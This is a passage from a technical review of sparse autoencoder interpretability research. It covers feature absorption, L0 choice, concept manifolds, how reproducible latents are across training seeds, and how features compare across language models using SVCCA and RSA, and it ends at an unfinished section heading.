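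Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and produced it in a toy SAE with four latents and four features. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then changed one feature, active on 5% of inputs, so that it fired only when another feature, active on 25%, also fired. The SAE absorbed the more common feature into the rarer one's latent and still learned the two independent features. At these rates, absorption lowers the pair's average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27, so even a small reduction can change what the SAE learns.

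They looked for the same effect in Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs and a task in which the model names a word's first letter. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the activation. One latent at layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean that it fired on every S-word and nothing else). But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe could classify that token and the model could spell it.

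A different latent fired on "short" instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting this latent to zero damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the latent affected the answer through the first-letter information it had absorbed.

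Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by taking tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's own latents fired. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its cosine with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. The cosine condition is weak, because about one random direction in nine would pass it in a model with 2,304 dimensions. Requiring a single dominant latent is much stricter and excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, so Chanin and colleagues think the metric probably underestimates absorption.

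"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE matched linear probes at classifying first letters. The absorption metric doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token.

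Absorption makes dictionaries harder to compare. In the arithmetic above, it doesn't change the decoder direction of the "starts with S" latent, so two SAEs could have "starts with S" latents with a decoder cosine of 1 that fail to activate on different words.

Feature splitting can be seen as an extreme case of absorption. If every word beginning with S had its own latent, and each included the direction $s$, the general latent would never need to fire. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes this outcome for punctuation. Separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks can each include the "punctuation mark" direction, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, even though the model may still use that category.

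### Setting the number of active latents wrongly

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents, has a correct value, and that an SAE forced below it will mix features that tend to occur together. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

A simplified calculation shows why training for sparsity can mix features. Suppose two perpendicular features, $a$ and $b$, have length 1, and an SAE without biases can use only one latent per activation. If one latent matches $a$ and another matches $b$, the squared error is 1 whenever both features occur. Tilting the latent for $b$ 10 degrees towards $a$ lowers that error to 0.66, while the error when $b$ occurs alone rises from 0 to only 0.03. For small tilts, the decrease in error is proportional to the tilt, while the increase is proportional to its square.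 Some tilt therefore lowers the average error whenever the two features sometimes occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five features, an average of two active at a time. They started one SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its latents came to include part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with theirs. When the correlation was negative, the latents included a negative component of the fifth feature instead. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly.

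In a larger experiment, 50 features had a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would rank the trained SAE above the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, though many latents remained correct. Lowering L0 to the right value during training fixed an SAE whose L0 started too high, but raising it did not fully fix one whose L0 started too low.

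Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions can serve as an indirect measure of whether an SAE's L0 is right. When latents mix features, their decoder directions overlap more, which raises this average. In the toy model, it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and small groups of latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On some SAEs, the average is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one.

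There may be no single best L0. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope performed best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, well below 200. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, but features within one SAE could also need different thresholds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this at an L0 of 750, where some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed.

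### Concepts that occupy several dimensions

In the examples so far, each feature has a single direction, so there is a correct dictionary that the SAE can fail to find. But some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues mention that Engels and colleagues found a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle.

Suppose a concept's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once and an average L1 norm of $4/\pi$, or about 1.27. Rotating all four by the same angle changes none of these numbers. Two SAEs could therefore reach the same loss with sets of latents 45 degrees apart, and no latent in one would have a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the other. The two SAEs agree only on the plane that contains the circle, so that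 plane is the only candidate here for a canonical unit.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional surface on which a concept's activations seem to lie. They found manifolds for days, years, colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

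An SAE could represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the space around it, or it could tile the manifold, with different latents covering different regions. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and kept those with explained variance above 0.85. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group reconstructed it. On average, accuracy kept improving well after the group had more latents than the manifold needed dimensions. The SAEs had spread each concept over many partly redundant latents. In the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, tracking the final digit, and others that tracked the decade.

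In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, decoder cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups, but measures of which latents fire together succeeded. Using a method built on those measures, Bhalla and colleagues also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still consider such grouping unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

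### Changing the training objective

Matryoshka SAEs directly penalise absorption. The designer picks a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, and the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves for every size $m$ in the set:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the "short" example, suppose the "starts with S" latent comes first and one of the sizes is 1. If that latent fires on "short", the first reconstruction is missing only $w$, so its squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the reconstruction error and reduces the L1 term by only 0.59, so the accurate dictionary has the lower loss unless the sparsity penalty's weight is above about 1.7. This protection requires a size that includes the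 general latent but not the specific one. Some Matryoshka SAEs draw new sizes at random during training, so the boundaries vary.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Matryoshka SAEs recovered a toy hierarchy almost perfectly, while a standard SAE's general latents did not fire whenever a more specific one did. Standard SAEs also showed absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions than the alternatives. They were also better at detecting concepts and at removing a chosen one, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took modestly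 longer to train.

Matryoshka training doesn't make a dictionary unique. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the method guarantees the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. The smaller reconstructions may also cause latents to mix correlated features. The first part of a Matryoshka dictionary is in effect a very small SAE, and according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE with too few latents tends to mix such features.

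Archetypal SAEs require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one in a relaxed version. Keeping directions near the data is meant to make separately trained dictionaries agree more often. This restriction does not prevent merging, because a blue-square latent can still use the average activation for blue squares as its direction.

### Using neurons instead

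Neurons avoid these problems with the SAE objective because they are part of the model and need no separate training. A given model also has only one set of neurons. Whether they are good units depends on how many separate jobs each neuron does and how many neurons the model needs at once.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller vision networks cover broader concepts. Where a small network has a single car neuron, a larger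 one has several for specific kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, but it depends on model size rather than on a researcher's choice of dictionary.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether written descriptions of neurons were accurate. In a fairly easy test, a judge model given a description could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's activation on each token in the range where it fires strongly. Replacing the real values with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

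Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person can understand how the model recalls the fact even though no single neuron stores it.

The number of neurons involved may be the biggest practical problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model therefore needs roughly 4,600 neurons per layer, while SAEs typically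 use tens or hundreds of latents at one site. This comparison favors SAEs, because their reconstruction errors can raise the loss by more than 2.9%. The counts don't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, since a model could need many neurons that each do one job.

Neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text and change models' behaviour. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they changed behaviour about as well as trained methods.

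## Retraining the dictionary to see which latents return

Unlike a model's neurons, an SAE's latents come from a separate training run that starts with random weights. If SAEs find the model's own units, retraining from another random starting point, or seed, should give the same latents in a different order. In published tests with commonly used settings, between 30% and about 75% of latents reappear.

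### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,040 in another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measure how often each latent returns as follows:

1. Train $N+1$ SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Choose one SAE as the anchor.
3. For each latent in the anchor, find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in each of the other SAEs.
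4. Count a match wherever that cosine is at least 0.7.
5. Divide the number of matches by $N$. The result is the latent's reappearance rate.

Suppose a latent's highest cosines in eight other SAEs are 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.42. Six of these meet a threshold of 0.7, so the reappearance rate is 6/8, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.65 would raise the rate to 0.88, and one of 0.9 would lower it to 0.5. With eight comparisons, the standard error is about 0.15. It would be about 0.04 with 95 comparisons, the number Gerasimov and colleagues made in their main experiment.

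Under this rule, several latents in one SAE can match the same latent in another. One-to-one matching prevents this by giving each latent a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total cosine. For example, latents A and B in one SAE might have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent X in another, and 0.3 and 0.4 with latent Y. A and B both match X under the highest-cosine rule. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with Y, because those cosines total 1.3, while pairing A with Y and B with X would total 1.1. B's cosine is then only 0.4, which is too low to count as a match.

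Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match latents one-to-one twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so this check can catch latents that write the same direction on different inputs, though not all of them. In the earlier absorption example, the "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" has a cosine of 0.71 with the correct encoder direction, so it would just pass. If it didn't fire on two such words, the cosine would be 0.58 and it would fail.

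### Why the estimates differ

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. They also trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% would lack a counterpart, so some latents must return much more often than others.

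Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. This is also the average share of one SAE's latents that have a match in another, so it is reasonable to compare it with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Many latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

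The choice between highest-cosine and one-to-one matching explains little of the gap. It made almost no difference to Paulo and Belrose's results, and Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same latents with both rules. Also requiring the encoders to match is stricter and may explain more of the gap.

Width is another possible cause, since the Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents as the GPT-2 ones. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent pattern. When they increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of latents at layer 7 that almost never returned fell from 8% to 5% in GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M. Wider SAEs may also need more training, and more training increased overlap in both studies. The size of the language model is a less convincing explanation, because SAEs on Gemma-2-2B were mostly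 more reproducible than those on GPT-2.

Whether latents return also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
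| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct activations less accurately. Their stability helps explain why Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between ReLU SAEs of the same size. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improves its reconstruction but makes it less stable.

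Some studies report an average cosine instead of the share of latents that returned. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report an average of about 0.80 for one-to-one matches between TopK SAEs. That doesn't mean 80% of latents returned. If half the latents had matches at 0.95 and half at 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average highest cosine as well as the share of latents above 0.7 and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

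### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents matter less to the model. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To make the comparison fair, the researchers switched off $4N$ unstable latents for every $N$ stable ones. They drew the latents at random ten times for each $N$, replaced GPT-2's activations with the resulting reconstructions, and measured explained variance and next-token loss.

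Switching off the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Switching off a quarter as many stable latents did considerably more damage. At these average rates, the unstable set would fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set, so firing frequency can't explain the difference. The test discards the SAE error term, but for both groups. Since it removes latents in random groups, it can't rule out that a few unstable latents are important.

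Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automated descriptions of unstable latents more often referred to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or "wr", while those of stable latents more often referred to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced test.

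An unstable latent can still have a clear meaning. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, but the latent's description predicted with 86.5% accuracy when it fired. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

### Different bases for the same subspace

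Individual unstable latents rarely return, but the part of activation space they occupy does. To measure how many dimensions a set of decoder directions spreads over, Gerasimov and colleagues used its effective rank. They put the directions in a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

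$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A set that extends equally along ten axes and no others has an effective rank of 10. The unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on how strictly Gerasimov and colleagues defined instability. Stable sets of the same size had an effective rank of about 620, or 80% to 81% of the dimensions.

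The main axes of one seed's unstable latents captured other seeds' unstable latents almost as well as those seeds' own axes did. A simple classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions worked about as well on another. So the unstable latents from different seeds seem to be different sets of directions that span much the same subspace. This may be a larger-scale version of what can happen with a circle of weekdays, which rotated sets of latents can describe equally well.

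Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The subspaces that different SAEs found for those 20 were still more similar than expected by chance.

The experiment shows that features in a shared subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a language model. A plane also takes up a much smaller share of the whole space than the region that unstable latents occupy in GPT-2. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so agreement between seeds is stronger evidence when it involves only a few axes.

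Pooling several runs can make a dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that returned most often. After a little more training, this SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. But the training moved some latents towards directions that return less often, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

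### How much training data reproducible latents need

An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its latents have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It measured loss recovered, which is 1 if replacing activations with their reconstructions doesn't worsen the model's predictions and 0 if it worsens them as much as setting the activations to zero. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and about 80 active, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, close to the reference's 0.987, but the latents needed much more training to match the reference's.

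| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings paired the latent with the same reference latent, however low the cosines. A strict match also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE trained for 50 million tokens on Qwen3-8B, 18% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3.

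Other experiments comparing different seeds show the same delay. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average highest cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of chance level.

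Agreement between runs is also harder to interpret if they began with the same weights. The studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues used different starting weights but fed the data to every run in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. Ghosh and colleagues' runs probably shared starting weights, because in two of their three example pairs, both latents have the same index, such as 2782 and 2782. Between independently initialised SAEs of that size, the chance that a given latent's partner has the same index is less than 1 in 16,000. If the runs did share starting weights, some of the agreement in the table may come from that, because decoder directions can stay near where they started. The numbers would then measure the effect of more data, not of changing the seed.

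Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similar latents in different layers are weaker evidence of shared structure than they appear.

### When two dictionaries should converge

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, as the total amount of data grows:

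- Both runs use the same architecture and minimise the same loss on the same distribution of activations.
- With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over the whole distribution, for all possible SAEs at once.
- Training gets closer and closer to the lowest loss possible on its data.
- Every SAE with the lowest possible loss has the same directions, apart from order, and no clearly different set of directions comes arbitrarily close to that loss. This condition is called identifiability.

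In the proof, both runs approach the lowest loss on the whole distribution given enough data. Only one set of directions achieves that loss, so both runs approach that set and therefore each other. The theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes.

Identifiability is the most doubtful condition in practice. If two bases for a subspace give the same loss, more data won't make SAEs learn the same one. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, 20 times as many as Ghosh and colleagues' reference SAE used. The third condition is also doubtful, because SAE training can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change reduces the loss but a very different dictionary would. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima.

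Song and colleagues give a set of conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. Each SAE must reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly with exactly $k$ active latents. Its encoder must also recover the latent values from any activation built with at most $k$ of its decoder directions. Finally, the data must contain a sufficiently varied set of examples. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the theorem uses a set of

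$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, that number has more than 360 digits. A smaller set may be enough in practice, but nobody can check whether real activations contain a suitable one. Reconstruction isn't close to perfect either, since explained variance for the GPT-2 SAE of that size was 0.892.

Song and colleagues also used artificial data to show that disagreement between runs doesn't always mean the latents are wrong. When they gave SAEs 160 latents to represent 80 true features, the latents' directions had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones but only 0.77 with those from other runs. The SAEs had spare latents, and each run used them differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

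### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single SAE which latents would return. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70m, using different random seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had none. They left out latents with one match, which makes prediction easier.

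The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because SAEs might have more freedom to rotate directions there. A random stable latent was more crowded than a random unstable one 81.6% of the time. Ranking by firing frequency got 61.0%, and guessing would get 50%. A classifier that combined crowding with five other statistics got 86.9%.

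A crowded latent might seem stable only because it has more chances to match something nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. In a second test, matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median correlation of 0.03 or less.

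This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions. Crowding depends on a latent's ten nearest neighbours, whereas effective rank describes a whole set of latents. Even 450 dimensions can contain thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

The classifier worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2, it did worse than guessing until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model. It was then right 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier trained on GPT-2. The classifier can help researchers decide which latents to trust when retraining would take too much compute, but it is untested on SAEs other than TopK.

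### Whether matched latents have the same effect

A latent that returns across many seeds does not depend on one particular random initialization. It also probably reflects something the language model learned, because the share of stable latents fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. But such a latent may still have no effect on the output, like the invented chess latent. Song and colleagues warn that "consistency is not a substitute for faithfulness", and Lim and colleagues note that latents firing together may play different causal roles.

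*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have similar effects in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution, separately removed the contribution of its one-to-one match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched the latents to those of an SAE with random decoder directions.

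Some pairs failed because every latent had to have a partner, even if none was a good match. But even a pair with a cosine of 0.7 would often fail this test. Suppose two latents always fire together with equal strength, and their decoder directions have cosine $c$. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the squared size of one contribution, is $2 - 2c$. At $c = 0.7$ this is 0.6, but Li's limit is equivalent to 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.875. This calculation applies at the layer where Li removed the latents, but applying the same limit there correctly predicted the result at the output for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting.

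A pair can pass Li's test even if neither latent has much effect on the model's output. The test compares the two effects with each other, and Li included latents whose removal changed the output by as little as one ten-thousandth of its size.

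## Comparing features between small and large models

Cosine similarity between decoder directions only works within one language model. Directions from Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries and those from Gemma-2-9B have 3,584, so they have no dot product. Even with matching dimensions, the comparison wouldn't work, because each model has its own axes. If two models had identical features but one model's activations were a random rotation of the other's, the cosine similarities between their decoder directions would be no better than chance.

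Researchers work around this problem by matching latents that fire on the same text, by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's, or by training a single dictionary on several models. Each method can support weak universality, the claim that models share many features, but none can establish the strong claim that they share all of them.

### Matching latents after training

Lan and colleagues ran 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text through two models at a time and recorded every latent's value on every token. They paired each latent in the smaller model's SAE with the latent in the other model's SAE whose values correlated most strongly with its own. The two models had to share a tokenizer so that their tokens would line up.

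This is very little text for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire two or three times in the sample, and one of the 16,384 candidates could easily fire on the same tokens by chance. A check with 90,000 tokens gave similar results, but such a latent would still fire only about nine times.

Lan and colleagues then removed several kinds of pairs:

- pairs in which a latent's five strongest examples included punctuation, a space, a line break or a padding token
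- pairs whose five strongest examples had no token in common
- pairs in which several latents had the same partner
- pairs with a correlation below 0.1

The filters usually kept about 20% of the pairs. The share was between 10% and 30% in most comparisons, and 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 of 32,768 pairs passed the token filters, and 4,796 of those were one-to-one.

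Two models may share a feature even when a pair of latents is discarded. Lan and colleagues point out that a latent that fires on "!" may be responding to the words before it. Two latents that both fire on exclamation marks could therefore carry different information, and it would be hard to find the right match for either using correlation on so little text.

The surviving pairs can also be used to test whether the two models arrange their latents in similar ways. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the decoder directions of the paired latents in one model, and let the rows of $Y$ be the directions of their partners in the other model, in the same order. $X$ and $Y$ can have different numbers of columns.

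Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the axes along which its rows vary most, giving $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $U_X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $U_Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs. It repeats this for further, uncorrelated sums and averages the results:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \operatorname{corr}(U_X a_j,\; U_Y b_j).$$

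Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance $D_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\|$ between every two latents in one model, does the same in the other, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is high if, for example, a "king" latent is closer to a "queen" latent than to a "Tuesday" latent in both models.

Rotating either space changes neither score, but stretching or shrinking it along one axis can lower RSA. Suppose three latents lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and at (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) in the other. The distances between them are 2, 1 and 2.24 in the first model and 0.5, 1 and 1.12 in the second, so RSA falls to 0.5. The canonical correlations stay at 1 because a weighted sum can undo the shrinking, as long as the first step keeps both axes.

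This may partly explain why SVCCA scores are much higher than RSA scores. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195. Randomly paired latents scored 0.009 and 0.0004. The two models' latents have strongly related linear structure, but the distances between latents in one model only loosely match those in the other.

| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
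|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B, base and instruction-tuned | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 10–30% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0.30 |
| Pythia-70m, two SAE seeds on the same model | 2–4% | 0.38 |

In the last row, two SAEs trained on the same model scored much lower than SAEs trained on two different Gemma models. The Pythia SAEs in that row were trained on only 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia SAEs were trained on about 8 billion. SVCCA scores therefore depend heavily on the quality of the SAEs, and a low score between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

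Filtering out latents also affects the score. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, removing latents that fired on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score between two SAEs from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the increase depended on which latents were removed. The higher score applies only to the latents that remain.

To test whether the similarity could come from the text alone, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy whose weights were random outside the embedding layer. The filters kept about 1% of pairs, and both similarity scores were very low. This suggests that the similarity between trained models reflects something they learned.

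Small groups of latents need their own baselines because SVCCA can fit weighted sums to a few points more easily than to many. When Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, 228 latents for words about time had an SVCCA score of 0.59, compared with 0.05 after they shuffled which latents were paired. For 24 emotion latents, the scores were 0.83 and 0.15. Similarity also varied by topic and model. Latents for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia comparison but only 0.39 in a comparison of Gemma 1 with Gemma 2, which was not significantly above the shuffled score.

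*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layers 14 and 19, and RSA at 0.22, while random pairs had SVCCA scores of 0.005 to 0.034. Early layers scored about 0.35. These results agree closely with Lan and colleagues', but both studies used the same pair of models, so they don't give independent evidence that the finding holds for other models.

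Son and colleagues also tested groups that combined two topics. Emotions and time together scored 0.62, while countries and people scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled partners. The researchers suggest that models rarely group countries with people. But the first comparison used layer 10 of both models, and the second compared layer 10 with layer 19, so the choice of layers could also explain the difference.

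Matching therefore supports weak universality for the latents that pass the filters. It can't support strong universality because most latents don't pass, and we can't tell whether an unmatched latent comes from a difference between the language models or between the SAEs. Even two SAEs trained on the same model may share as few as 30% of their latents.

### Fitting a map between two models

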